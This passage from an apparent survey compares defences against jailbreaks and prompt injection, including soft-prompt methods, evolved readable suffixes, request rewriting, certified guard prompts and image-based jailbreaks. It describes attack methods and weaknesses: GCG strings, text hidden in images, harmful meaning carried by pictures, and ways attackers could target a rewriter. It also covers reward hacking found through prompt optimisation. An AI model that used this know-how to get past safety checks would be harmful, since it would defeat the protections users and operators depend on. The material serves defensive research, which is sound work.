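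The full objective adds two terms. One has the same form but uses a direction for harmfulness, to keep the two groups distinguishable. The other penalises changes outside the four chosen dimensions, because a hidden state in a model of this size typically has 4,096 numbers, and optimising only four dimensions could spoil the rest. Without the penalty, the average win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, fell from 63.5% to 52.6%. Removing the harmfulness term made little difference.

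DRO's loss uses only the 200 questions, each labelled as harmful or harmless. It doesn't use target answers, unlike PAT, which has to make particular sentences more likely.

### How well DRO worked

Zheng and colleagues compared DRO with ordinary prompt tuning. Both methods started from the same written prompt and trained on the same questions, but prompt tuning used model-written answers as targets. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that the eight models answered.

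| Test | No prompt | Written prompt | Prompt tuning | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaliciousInstruct (100 harmful questions) | 46.9% | 9.8% | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| AdvBench | 49.4% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| AdvBench with GCG strings | 54.1% | 13.3% | 9.4% | 3.1% |

DRO also refused fewer harmless questions than the written prompt (2.0% versus 7.1%). The reported rates of harmful answers may be too low, because Llama Guard, the judge, missed many harmful answers in JailbreakBench's comparison of judges. GCG was the only jailbreak tested, using strings that came from Llama 2 and were not optimised against DRO.

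Learned vectors can also make a model less safe. GCG attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 27% of the time with prompt tuning, compared with 2% with no safety prompt.

The changes DRO makes are hard to see. Zheng and colleagues optimised 24 prompts and looked up the real tokens nearest to the learned vectors. For 18 of the prompts, those tokens exactly matched the original text. An operator who translated the vectors back into words would therefore usually read the old instructions, although the model now behaves differently.

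In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) retested DRO on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. They tried 16 values of ρ, a weight that multiplies the loss on harmless requests.

| Safety prompt | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 11.6% |
| Written | 13.8% | 19.6% |
| DRO, ρ = 0 | 0.2% | 61.5% |
| DRO, ρ = 5 | 8.9% | 10.7% |
| DRO, ρ = 1,000 | 25.4% | 11.9% |

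With ρ = 5, DRO did better than the written prompt on both measures. This result somewhat overstates DRO's performance, because the paper's table shows the best test result for each ρ. During training, 137 versions of the DRO prompt did better than the written one on both measures, but only 88 of them did so on new requests.

The same paper compares vectors and words more directly. Dherin and colleagues trained both soft and hard prompts with a loss that rewards strongly changing the model's internal state on harmful requests while leaving it unchanged on harmless ones. Compared with the written prompt, the best soft prompt reduced harmful answers by 3.9 percentage points and over-refusal by 4.0, while the best unreadable suffix reduced them by 2.8 and 3.6 points. The confidence intervals overlap, so vectors had at most a small advantage over tokens on this model. What a prompt is optimised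 for may matter more than whether it is made of words.

### Why one fixed vector has limited influence

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what a fixed vector can do within an attention layer, the part of a model that combines information from different tokens. The layer's output at each position is a weighted average of vectors from the tokens there. If an added vector receives a share α of the weight, then

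new output = αv + (1 − α) × old output,

where v depends only on the added vector.

Suppose a position gave 60% of its attention to one word in the request and 40% to another. If the added vector takes 20%, the words get 48% and 32%, still a ratio of 3 to 2. The layer's output moves towards v whatever the user wrote, and the request affects only the size of the move.

This limit is exact only when the layer's input stays the same. Later layers receive an altered input, so their attention can change. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that attention patterns changed in experiments, and changed more with longer prefixes. The limit is therefore compatible with the results of DRO, whose fixed vectors moved harmful and harmless requests in opposite directions by the top layer. Petrov and colleagues conclude that soft prompts can bring out skills a model already has but may fail to teach it new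 ones. If so, a fixed soft prompt should work best on models that have already learned to refuse.

### How DDPO makes a vector for each request

DDPO avoids the limit by letting v depend on the request. Obidov and colleagues first choose the layer at which to act. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the model and, at every layer, compare the last token's hidden states using cosine similarity,

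cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They average this over all pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt and pick the layer N with the lowest average. In the five models they tested, it was between 62% and 81% of the way through. The measure is rather crude. It ignores how similar the harmful prompts are to one another, so a layer where all prompts look different would also score well.

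DDPO then handles each request as follows:

1. The software adds an empty placeholder after the request. The first N layers process the request and ignore the placeholder.
2. DDPO reads the last token's hidden state, h, at layer N.
3. A small network with two layers turns h into a defensive vector e.
4. The software puts e in the placeholder and lets the remaining layers attend to it.
5. The model writes its answer, with the same e in place for every token.

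The small network has 512 units between its two layers. For a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, that comes to about 4.2 million weights, roughly 0.05% of an 8-billion-weight model. They are the only weights that training changes. The loss is

L = λ_harmful × L_harmful + λ_benign × L_benign.

L_harmful is low when the model is likely to give a preset refusal to harmful prompts, L_benign is low when it is likely to answer harmless prompts helpfully, and the two λs are weights. The objective is nearly the same as PAT's, but without the simulated attacker.

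### How well DDPO worked

Obidov and colleagues trained DDPO on 50 jailbreak examples, some from GCG and some written by people, and tested it on 230 new prompts for each of nine kinds of attack. They also trained a version with one fixed vector at the same layer, using the same data. In the table, "passed" is the share of 500 benign requests that passed.

| Model | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, fixed vector | Attacks, DDPO | Passed, no defence | Passed, fixed vector | Passed, DDPO |
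|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.77% | 12.32% | 0.77% | 94.5% | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 59.52% | 22.90% | 0.39% | 91.5% | 86.8% | 94.6% |
| Vicuna 13B | 35.39% | 47.20% | 0.68% | 90.9% | 96.0% | 95.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.63% | 9.52% | 1.40% | 69.4% | 70.0% | 93.2% |
| OpenChat 7B | 71.20% | 79.32% | 0.97% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 95.6% |

DDPO reduced the average attack success rate to 1.40% or less on every model, including those with little safety training. MMLU scores fell by at most two points.

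The test included seven kinds of attack that DDPO had not trained on, but most are gradient searches related to GCG. PAIR is the best check because its prompts are readable. Its success rate fell from 84.8% to 1.3% on DeepSeek and from 97.1% to 4.4% on OpenChat, which is strong evidence that DDPO learned more than the appearance of its training examples. Obidov and colleagues report no attack tuned against DDPO, so the results don't show how well it would resist an attacker who targets the small network.

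The fixed vector left three of the five models more vulnerable than they were with no defence. It also raised the benign pass rate on those three, so training had apparently found a vector that encourages answers in general. Obidov and colleagues take the comparison as proof that the vector must depend on the input. It does show that one fixed vector at that point is not enough. But the fixed version trains only 4,096 numbers, about a thousandth as many as DDPO, so the two differ in size as well as in whether the vector depends on the input. DRO, which is also fixed but uses many vectors at the input, did better than the single vector on four of the five models. Increasing the number of vectors in DDPO to five or ten brought no consistent benefit.

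### Is DDPO still a prompt?

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Late Prompt Tuning*, had already used the word "prompt" for vectors inserted halfway through a model. They used a small network to generate this soft prompt from the hidden states, aiming to classify text more accurately. They argue that training works better when the prompt is closer to the output, as long as enough layers remain for it to influence the answer. On ten tasks, ordinary prompt tuning averaged 84.9%. Moving a fixed prompt to the middle raised this to 87.9%, and generating it from the input raised it to between 90.1% and 90.6%. A fixed vector in the middle of a model can therefore be useful, which makes the failure of DDPO's fixed version more surprising.

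DDPO's vector also behaves like a prompt in some respects. It occupies a position in the sequence, later layers attend to it as they would to a token, and the model still writes its own refusal.

However, most of the model has already processed the request by the time the vector is inserted. The small network's input is a state chosen because it separates harmful from harmless requests, and its training rewards one kind of output for each group. It could therefore do well by acting as a classifier that chooses between two learned vectors, one for refusing and one for answering. *The Safety Reminder* (2025), a defence for models that accept images, uses an explicit classifier, trained separately on hidden states, to decide when to insert a soft prompt. Dherin and colleagues distinguish optimised prompts from methods that need such a switch while the model runs, and DDPO is closer to the second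 group.

Unlike a filter, though, DDPO can make a model more likely to answer. On Llama 2 it raised the benign pass rate from 69% to 93%. This is useful when the small network classifies a request correctly. If an attacker got the network to classify a harmful request as harmless, the vector might make the model more likely to answer it.

The methods also need different kinds of access once optimisation is over.

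| Defence | What the operator keeps | What the running model must allow |
|---|---|---|
| PAT, RPO | A string of tokens | Text input |
| DRO | A set of vectors | Vector input |
| DDPO | A small network | Reading and changing hidden states |

Unlike the strings from PAT and RPO, DRO's vectors and DDPO's network work only with the model they were trained on, so a firm that rents a closed model can't use either unless the provider installs it.

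### Vectors that a provider could release

In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose that the provider train the vectors and add them to the model's vocabulary as special tokens. Any developer could then switch the defence on by placing the tokens before the input, or leave them out and get the original model.

Chen and colleagues designed their defence for prompt injection, in which the user is honest but an attacker has hidden instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. They state that it does not apply to jailbreaks, but the method is a useful comparison because it is prompt tuning with a different set of examples. Half of the training examples are clean and half contain an injected instruction, and in both cases the vector is trained to make the model answer the user's real instruction. Training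 five vectors took an hour on four A100 processors.

On a test with 31,000 examples, these vectors reduced the average success rate of injections on four open models to 0.24%. The rate was between 0.20% and 0.51% when the models were retrained, and stayed above 11% with written warnings or an automatically optimised text prompt. The optimised prompt had far fewer training examples, so the gap between vectors and words is probably smaller than it looks. Against GCG strings optimised with the vectors in place, the average success rate fell only from 95.2% to 48.8%, compared with averages between 29% and 38% for the retrained models.

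DefensiveTokens have vectors very different from those of ordinary tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the absolute values of the numbers in an average token's vector add up to 34, compared with 4,332 for a DefensiveToken. DRO's vectors stayed close to the written prompt, probably because DRO starts from words, while Chen and colleagues start DefensiveTokens from random numbers. They found that random numbers worked better than starting from text.

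The position of the vectors in the input mattered even more. In one test, placing five vectors at the end stopped every injection, but the model's win rate on ordinary instructions fell from 29.1% to 5.1%. With five vectors at the start, 0.5% of injections succeeded and the win rate was 28.5%.

Other researchers have since used the method. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes training 20 such vectors for a version of Llama 3.1 8B. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small gates instead of prompts. The gates adjust how much attention a model gives to trusted instructions and to outside text. A fixed vector can't change that balance within a single layer, according to the analysis by Petrov and colleagues. On Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-20B, the gates resisted adaptive attacks better than SecAlign++, a leading defence that retrains the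 model.

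## How can a defence be optimised without seeing inside the model?

PAT, RPO, DRO and DDPO all rely on gradients, so nobody can optimise them directly on a closed model. An operator can still send such a model text and judge its answers. Black-box prompt optimisation (BPO) uses judged answers to train a second model that rewrites each request. Defensive Prompt Patch and a 2026 student project instead evolve one fixed defence, keeping the versions that score best.

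### Training a model to rewrite requests

People often write vague requests, and a model may do better with a clearer version. In *Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to rewrite requests more clearly. They wanted to improve answers in general, not only to make them safer.

Their data came from four public collections in which people or GPT-4 had compared answers to the same request. Each example has a request X, a preferred answer Y_good and a rejected answer Y_bad. Cheng and colleagues gave all three to ChatGPT, which compared the answers and rewrote the request so that it would lead to answers like the preferred one:

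X_opt = LLM(X, Y_good, Y_bad).

After filtering, this gave 14,395 pairs of an original request and an improved version. Cheng and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B to produce the improved version from the original alone, by minimising

L = −(1/N) × the sum over t of log P(x_t | X, x₁, …, x_(t−1)),

where x₁ to x_N are the tokens of the improved version.

Suppose one collection contains the request "How do I get rid of a wasp nest?" The preferred answer recommends protective clothing and explains when to call a professional, while the rejected answer suggests burning the nest. ChatGPT identifies the preferred answer as safer and more complete, and rewrites the request as "How can I safely get rid of a wasp nest? Please include precautions and explain when to call a professional." The original and rewritten requests form one training pair.

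Later, a user types "how to get rid of rats". The rewriter has no answers to compare, but it has learned from many similar pairs to add a request for precautions. It might send the main model "How can I get rid of rats safely and effectively? Please include precautions for children and pets." The main model receives only this version and answers it.

The main model plays no part in the training, so one rewriter can work with any model that accepts text. Cheng and colleagues tested it on 732 ordinary requests from four sets. GPT-4 compared each model's answer to the rewritten request with its answer to the original. For GPT-3.5, the answer to the rewritten request won 54.1% of the comparisons and lost 32.2%, averaged over the four sets, with the rest tied. The paper reports the difference, 22.0 points, as an increase in win rate. The gain for GPT-4 was 10.1 points. With Claude as the judge,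 the gains were 19.3 points for GPT-3.5 and 9.2 for GPT-4.

Most of the improvement depends on learning from comparisons between answers. When ChatGPT rewrote the requests without learning from any preferences, GPT-3.5 gained only 4.6 points. Some of BPO's gain may also come from longer answers, because the rewriter often asks for more detail and judges tend to favour detailed answers. According to the paper's abstract, BPO can outperform DPO, a common way to retrain a model on preferred answers. On the two Vicuna models, however, the two methods effectively tied, with BPO ahead by less than one point.

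Rewriting each request was also more reliable than adding one fixed instruction. Cheng and colleagues ran OPRO on eight kinds of task, and on more than half of them its best instruction made GPT-3.5's answers worse. One instruction for summarising texts was to give the advantages and disadvantages of "this technique", whatever the text was about.

### Could rewriting stop a jailbreak?

Cheng and colleagues read 500 rewritten requests and described four common patterns. The rewriter adds a request for an explanation, more detail, hints about what to cover, or an emphasis on safety. For example, a request for a joke about cats and dogs gets a reminder to keep it harmless, and a request for a drinking game gets a mention of safety guidelines. The rewriter turns "How to hot wire a car" into a question about car security measures.

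None of these is a jailbreak. The paper reports no attack success rate and no count of how often the safety pattern appeared, so its only evidence on safety is a few examples. The gains of 22.0 and 10.1 points measure the quality of ordinary answers. Other researchers regard rewriting as a type of jailbreak defence. *SoK* includes it among methods that process the input. *SecurityLingua* (2025) proposes compressing prompts instead, and argues that rewriting and the other existing types of defence all have major practical limitations.

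Rewriting the user's prompt could help for three reasons. Strings found by gradient search depend on their exact tokens, so a paraphrase would probably break them. An instruction to ignore the safety rules reaches the main model only if the rewriter copies it. Someone who asks about hot-wiring a car also gets useful information instead of a refusal.

The main danger is that attackers will target the rewriter, which has to process every prompt they send. It is a small model and is probably easier to fool than many of the models it would protect. If it fails to detect a harmful request, the detail and hints it adds could turn a clumsy request into a more effective one. Its output is also partly random, so an attacker could resubmit a request until a rewrite kept the harmful meaning.

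BPO's training data gives the rewriter mixed guidance on unsafe requests. For three of the four collections, ChatGPT had instructions to make any unsafe request completely harmless while preserving the user's meaning and intent, which is impossible when the intent is harmful. The instructions for the fourth collection, which supplied about a third of the pairs, left out the rule about unsafe requests.

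Ordinary users can also suffer when the rewriter changes what they meant. Cheng and colleagues give several examples of errors:

- A request for a short essay on the Second World War became a request for a detailed one.
- "Open up a discussion about a given topic" became a request to discuss the future of artificial intelligence.
- A request for five facts about dolphins from a supplied text lost the text.

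They also ran the rewriter five times on a question about what would have happened if Alan Turing had not cracked the Enigma code. The Holocaust, which the user had not mentioned, became one of the main topics.

A car owner who has lost the key may have a good reason to ask how to hot-wire it. With BPO, the owner would get an answer to a different question and might not know why. A refusal at least makes clear that the model won't help. An operator could reduce this problem by showing users the rewritten request. Rewriting therefore seems more promising for careless or ambiguous requests than against determined attackers, but only tests with real jailbreaks could settle this.

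### Evolving a readable suffix

In *Defensive Prompt Patch*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced a method of the same name (DPP) that uses a genetic algorithm to search for a suffix in ordinary English. The algorithm keeps a population of candidates, combines parts of the good ones and makes random changes. The researchers adapted the algorithm from a version of the AutoDAN attack that evolves readable jailbreaks.

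The search begins with a handwritten suffix, which GPT-4 rewrites several times to create the population. DPP then repeats these steps:

1. It scores every suffix and keeps the top tenth unchanged.
2. It gives each word a score based on the suffixes that contain it, and uses these scores to decide which synonyms to substitute.
3. After five rounds of word changes, it swaps sentences between pairs of good suffixes and occasionally has GPT-4 revise one.

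The score of a suffix is

S = α × log P(refusal | jailbreak + suffix) + β × log P(helpful answer | harmless request + suffix).

Xiong and colleagues used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The score has the same two parts as PAT's objective, but DPP needs only the score's value, not its gradient. (One table in the paper lists DPP as gradient-based, although none of the steps the paper describes uses a gradient.) DPP is still not fully black-box, because the operator needs to know how likely the model is to give a particular answer, and a service that returns only text doesn't reveal this.

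For Llama 2, Xiong and colleagues set the refusal weight α to 1 and the helpfulness weight β to 10. They reversed these values for Mistral, the other model tested, which has less safety training. Suppose that suffix A gives log-probabilities of −2 for the refusal and −1 for the helpful answer, while suffix B gives −1 and −1.5. With the Llama 2 weights, A scores −12 and B scores −16, so A ranks higher. With the Mistral weights, A scores −21 and B scores −11.5, so B ranks higher.

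The table shows the average success rate of six attacks prepared on the undefended models, along with the win rate on AlpacaEval.

| Defence | Llama 2 7B: attacks | Llama 2 7B: win rate | Mistral 7B: attacks | Mistral 7B: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 81.4% | 98.5% | 90.3% |
| Self-reminder | 6.3% | 64.8% | 48.2% | 88.8% |
| Goal prioritisation | 10.0% | 34.3% | 22.2% | 56.6% |
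| RPO | 16.8% | 79.2% | not tested | not tested |
| DRO | not tested | not tested | 28.3% | 85.1% |
| DPP | 3.8% | 83.0% | 2.0% | 75.1% |

On Llama 2, DPP had the best result on both measures. On Mistral, it stopped far more attacks than any other defence but lowered the win rate by 15 points. Attacks tuned against the suffix succeeded more often, 15.9% of the time on Llama 2 and 46.9% on Mistral, although the mix of attacks was slightly different.

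The wording of the Mistral suffix casts some doubt on its 2.0% attack success rate. It tells the model to begin with "I'm sorry" if the request "relates to defective components". Xiong and colleagues scored most answers by looking for refusal phrases, including "I'm sorry", so the suffix makes the model write something that counts as a refusal even if a harmful answer follows. For three of the attacks, the list of refusal phrases also includes "never" and "is not", which would appear in many harmful answers. Part of the improvement is probably real, because a model that starts with an apology is more likely to refuse. But judging the full answers might well give a higher attack success rate.

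The self-reminder was also at a disadvantage in this comparison, because Xiong and colleagues used a one-sentence version that told Mistral to be "a responsible ChatGPT".

Xiong and colleagues also ran the search on Llama 2 from two other starting texts. One of the resulting suffixes is almost a paraphrase of the self-reminder, telling the model to "stay alert" and avoid harmful or misleading content. It reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%, compared with 6.3% for the self-reminder, and had a win rate of 70.7% instead of 64.8%. This is a modest improvement over a similar suffix. They acknowledge that a poor starting text leads to a poor result.

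In their test on Starling-7B, GCG still succeeded 78% of the time with the RPO suffix made for that model, whereas Zhou and colleagues had reported 4%. Success rates from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

An operator can also search over several safeguards at once. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small proof of concept that used Optuna, a standard optimisation program, to choose combinations of safety prompts and filters for a frozen model. Optuna found good combinations much faster than an exhaustive search.

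### Evolving a rule that inserts characters

A defence can alter the user's text instead of adding an instruction. In a master's thesis at Brno University of Technology, *A Novel Defense Method against Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models*, Kaška (2026) evolved a rule that inserts punctuation and other special characters into the text. The idea is that many jailbreaks depend on their exact form, while a model can still understand an ordinary question with a few stray symbols in it.

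A rule specifies which parts of the text to change and which characters to insert before, after or around them. For instance, a rule that puts an asterisk on either side of every fourth word would turn "Please explain how tides work near the coast" into "Please explain how \*tides\* work near the \*coast\*". Genetic programming, which applies a genetic algorithm to small programs, combines and alters such rules. Each candidate rule modifies a set of jailbreaks, the target model answers them, and a judge model scores the answers. The search needs only text from the target model, so the method is fully black-box.

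A short paper on the project, Kaška's *Evolving Robust Defenses*, reports tests with 22 attacks on 33 open models. The judge scored answers from 0 for a refusal to 10 for full compliance with a harmful request.

| Measure | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on harmful requests | 6.65 | 4.49 |
| Answers scoring 8 to 10 | 49.8% | 26.9% |
| Answers scoring 0 to 2 | 6.1% | 50.1% |

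The rule made refusals much more common, but more than a quarter of the answers still complied almost fully. With the rule, the models answered 87.8% of harmless requests normally, within 1.1 percentage points of the share without the rule. This is a good sign, because the search did not test harmless requests and only penalised rules that made the text much longer.

Kaška also compared the rule with three other defences, including goal prioritisation and Llama Guard, by adding the fall in harmful compliance to any change in normal answers:

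S = (M_without − M_with) + (B_with − B_without),

where M is the score on harmful requests and B is the score on harmless ones. The rule came first in 73.4% of the combinations of model and attack. This shows how often it won, but not by how much.

This is unusually broad for a student project, and few papers on defensive prompts test close to 33 models. Kaška also chose the judge carefully, comparing several models with labels from five people on 1,104 examples. However, the same judge scored both the search and the final test, so the rule may score well partly because of that judge's mistakes. Kaška did not test adaptive attacks, and an attacker who knew a fixed rule could prepare text that still worked after the insertions.

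According to Kaška's thesis, a rule evolved on one model also worked on others that split text into tokens quite differently. That makes sense because the rule works on characters, whereas PAT and RPO search for particular tokens.

### Setting a limit on missed attacks

GEPA would suit an operator with black-box access better than Black-Box Tuning, which needs a service that accepts vectors. The closest thing to a jailbreak defence built with GEPA seems to be the method in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026), which optimises the system prompt of a separate guard. The guard is a general-purpose model told to block or allow each message. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues tested the method mainly on prompt injection and leaks of confidential information, although one of their test sets includes some jailbreaks.

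PAT and DPP balance safety and helpfulness by adding the two together with weights. Jawad and colleagues' main contribution is to replace this weighted sum with a limit α, set by the operator, on the share of attacks that the guard may miss. Among the prompts that meet the limit, their method chooses the one that allows the most harmless messages.

A prompt that misses 8% of the attacks in a test might miss more in use, so the method needs a safety margin. In the simpler of two versions, GEPA writes 20 prompts using different samples of the training data. The method then tests each prompt on separate data, calculates an upper bound on its true miss rate, and accepts the prompt only if the bound is below α. The calculation accounts for the number of prompts, because one of 20 could easily do well by luck.

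If a prompt misses none of m attacks, the upper bound is

1 − (δ/20)^(1/m),

where δ is the accepted chance that any of the 20 bounds is wrong. Jawad and colleagues set δ = 0.1. With 30 attacks, the bound is 16%, so even a perfect score can't meet a limit of 10%. It takes at least 51 attacks.

The other version, called CRISP, uses the test results to guide further rewriting. It restricts how much the search can learn from the test data, so that the guarantee remains valid. These are the results for GPT-4o mini as the guard on BIPIA, a set of prompt injections:

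| Prompt | Attacks missed | Harmless messages allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Not optimised | 60% | 90% |
| GEPA alone | 33% | 90% |
| GEPA with a 20% limit | 12% | 86% |
| CRISP with a 20% limit | 11% | 86% |
| CRISP with a 10% limit | 2% | 58% |

Ordinary GEPA nearly halved the miss rate without rejecting more harmless messages, but it still missed a third of the attacks. A limit of 20% reduced the miss rate much further, and the share of harmless messages accepted fell by only four percentage points. The stricter limit caused a far larger drop. In four of twelve settings, none of GEPA's 20 prompts met the limit, while CRISP always found one that did.

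The guarantee holds only for attacks like those in the test data. Jawad and colleagues also let an attacker make up to 100 attempts per example, which the guarantee doesn't cover. At least one attempt got past GEPA's prompt in 80% of examples, and past CRISP's prompt with the 10% limit in at most 7%. However, that CRISP prompt also blocked 42% of harmless messages.

An operator should also optimise a prompt under the conditions in which the model will run. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that generate several answers and select one. In one example, a system answers two questions by choosing the most common answer to each. One prompt is right 40% of the time on one question and 90% on the other, while a second prompt is right 62% of the time on both. With a single answer, the first prompt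 is better on average, at 65% to 62%. With a vote among ten answers, the second is better, at about 77% to 63%, because voting raises success rates above one half and lowers those below it. In the paper's tests on helpfulness and harmlessness requests, the best prompt also depended on the number of answers and the weight given to each goal.

### What a readable prompt reveals

Zhou and colleagues chose unreadable text for RPO because they doubted that readable prompts could protect as well. But DPP's suffixes are English sentences, and they stopped more attacks than RPO on Llama 2. Readable text may therefore protect at least as well, although the phrase matching makes this evidence uncertain.

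A readable prompt lets people check what the search learned. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested this on tasks with deliberately flawed scoring. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in the scoring to get a high score without doing the task properly. In one task, a model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then list possible faults in its answer. The judge read the list, so the model could score better by hiding the faults.

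Biddulph and Carroll ran GEPA on three tasks like this and compared its prompts with the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. When a GEPA prompt led to frequent hacking, it usually described the trick openly. The trained models' reasoning mentioned the trick less consistently. In most GEPA runs, the researchers told the optimising model to look for such tricks, which makes an open description more likely, but the prompts seemed more revealing than the reasoning even in runs without that instruction.

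An operator can then edit the prompt. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model remove the passages about hacking, which made hacking less common and improved performance on the real goal. Long prompts are harder to check, because many of their instructions have no effect. A second procedure removed such instructions, often making the prompts much shorter without lowering their scores.

These tasks did not involve jailbreaks, but DPP's suffix for Mistral shows why the finding matters for defences. A reader can see that the search found a way to produce an apology, and that "defective components" is a strange description of harmful requests, probably the result of replacing words with poor synonyms. An unreadable suffix could exploit the scoring in the same way without any visible sign. Reading the prompt also helps check the feedback, because corrupted feedback can lead an optimiser to write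 a less safe prompt, as Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) showed in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*

Xiong and colleagues measured readability by perplexity, which is low when a language model can predict the text well. DPP's suffix for Llama 2 scored 57 and RPO's scored 8,781. But the handwritten self-reminder, which is easy to understand, scored 298, higher than DPP's suffix, so perplexity is a better measure of predictability than of clarity.

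The suffix for Llama 2 is also hard to interpret, though its words are plain: "Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question." The request for thoroughness may explain the slightly higher win rate. The suffix doesn't mention safety, yet the attack success rate fell from 51.5% to 3.8%. Biddulph and Carroll found that optimised prompts can leave out behaviour that a model shows without being told. Llama 2 already refuses most plain harmful requests, so the suffix may only need to disrupt the jailbreak. Perhaps almost any polite sentence after the attacker's text would do this. Xiong and colleagues could have checked by putting an unrelated sentence in the same place, but they don't report doing so.

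## Why can an image get past a defence written for text?

Many language models now accept images as well as text, so an attacker can put part of a harmful request in an image. The model may have learned to refuse the same request in text, but its safety training may hardly have covered images. If this is why image jailbreaks work, replacing the image with a written description should restore the refusals. On older open models it mostly does, though removing the image is only part of the reason.

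### How a picture becomes part of the prompt

A typical multimodal model joins a language model to a vision encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into a list of vectors. A connecting layer then converts these into the kind of vectors the language model receives for tokens. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes two common designs for this layer. One applies a single linear projection to the picture's vectors, and the other uses learned queries to extract a fixed number of vectors relevant to the text.

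The vectors a model receives from an image are much like a soft prompt, except that the user supplies them. Small changes to the image can move these vectors almost continuously, while a typed message can use only tokens from the model's vocabulary.

Developers usually do safety training on text, as Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) note in *OmniSafeBench-MM*. Image jailbreaks would then be a case of mismatched generalisation, like requests in unusual encodings.

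Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, gave two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, the same requests with a picture and with a caption in its place. They then trained a simple classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones from the models' hidden states. It was right about 90% of the time with captions but only 65% with pictures. A classifier trained on the caption versions labelled as safe about 70% of the harmful requests that came with pictures. Even blank pictures moved the hidden states towards the "safe" side.

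The comparison is imperfect because the model that wrote the captions could see the request, and may have stated the harm more plainly than the picture did. But other work supports the same conclusion. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) also found that models represent inputs with a blank or random image differently from text-only inputs. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) reports that models with a larger gap between image and text vectors are less safe, and that the gap arises in pretraining.

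However, adding a picture is not always enough. When Liu and colleagues paired harmful questions with unrelated pictures, LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to only 5.1% of questions about illegal activity and 2.3% of those about hate speech. Pictures related to the question raised these rates considerably.

### Three kinds of image jailbreak

Some attackers use gradients to make small changes to a picture's pixels, much as in the attacks on image classifiers that Mądry and colleagues studied. In tests by Jia and colleagues, three attacks that change only the picture succeeded between 15% and 48% of the time on MiniGPT-4. These attacks need white-box access to the target or to a similar model.

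Other attacks put the request into the picture as writing, which the model can read but a filter that checks only typed text can't. These attacks have become less effective on the best closed models. Jia and colleagues found that one of them, FigStep, succeeded 4% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, 16% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and between 28% and 51% on five open models. They counted only answers that were harmful, on topic and reasonably detailed, so a looser standard would give higher rates.

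In the remaining kind of attack, the picture supplies the harmful meaning and the text looks harmless. For example, a question about gaining someone's trust could become a request for help with fraud when it comes with a photograph of an elderly person. No filter that checks only the text could catch this. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models with pictures and texts that hid the harm to different degrees, and the models generally refused less often as the text became less explicit. But hiding the harm in the picture as well made the answers less useful to an attacker. With harmless-looking text, 93% of answers were relevant to the request when the picture showed the harm openly, and only 51% when the picture looked harmless too.

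### What MM-SafetyBench measures

Liu and colleagues built MM-SafetyBench to measure how often a relevant picture leads a model to give an answer it should not give. GPT-4 wrote 1,680 questions in 13 categories. Each question is paired with three pictures, for a total of 5,040 pairs: one from an image generator, one containing only writing, and one combining the two. The text refers to the picture instead of naming the harmful thing, so the benchmark covers both writing in pictures and pictures that supply the meaning.

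The definition of an unsafe answer varies by category. In eight categories, such as fraud and physical harm, an answer is unsafe if it contains harmful content. In two political categories, it is unsafe if the model expresses an opinion. In the legal, financial and health categories, it is unsafe unless the model says that it isn't qualified and warns of the risks, so sound advice about a headache would count as a successful attack if it lacked the disclaimer.

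These five categories strongly affect the overall score. The table splits the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with each category counting equally.

| Input | Eight harmful categories | Politics and professional advice | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 11.4% | 88.4% | 41.0% |
| Generated picture | 16.1% | 92.2% | 45.4% |
| Writing in a picture | 55.2% | 97.6% | 71.5% |
| Both | 55.6% | 98.6% | 72.1% |

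On politics and professional advice, the model nearly always failed even without a picture, so adding one could do little to make it less safe. In the harmful categories, images containing writing multiplied the attack success rate by almost five, while generated pictures added less than five percentage points.

The generated pictures may be weak partly because they don't always convey the harmful intent. To build their own benchmark, Shi and colleagues checked MM-SafetyBench by hand and kept only 430 pairs, rejecting those in which the picture and text together failed to express that intent. A model can also seem safe because it misreads the picture. Liu and colleagues therefore recorded refusals separately and found, for instance, that the IDEFICS model's answers were safe because they were irrelevant.

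### Turning the picture back into words

Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, introduced a defence called ECSO, which relies on the safety training the language model already has. It needs no further training and works in four steps:

1. The model answers the request as usual, with the picture.
2. The model reads its own answer and judges whether it is harmful. If not, the user receives it.
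3. If the answer is harmful, the model describes the picture, with the user's question in view so that it includes relevant details.
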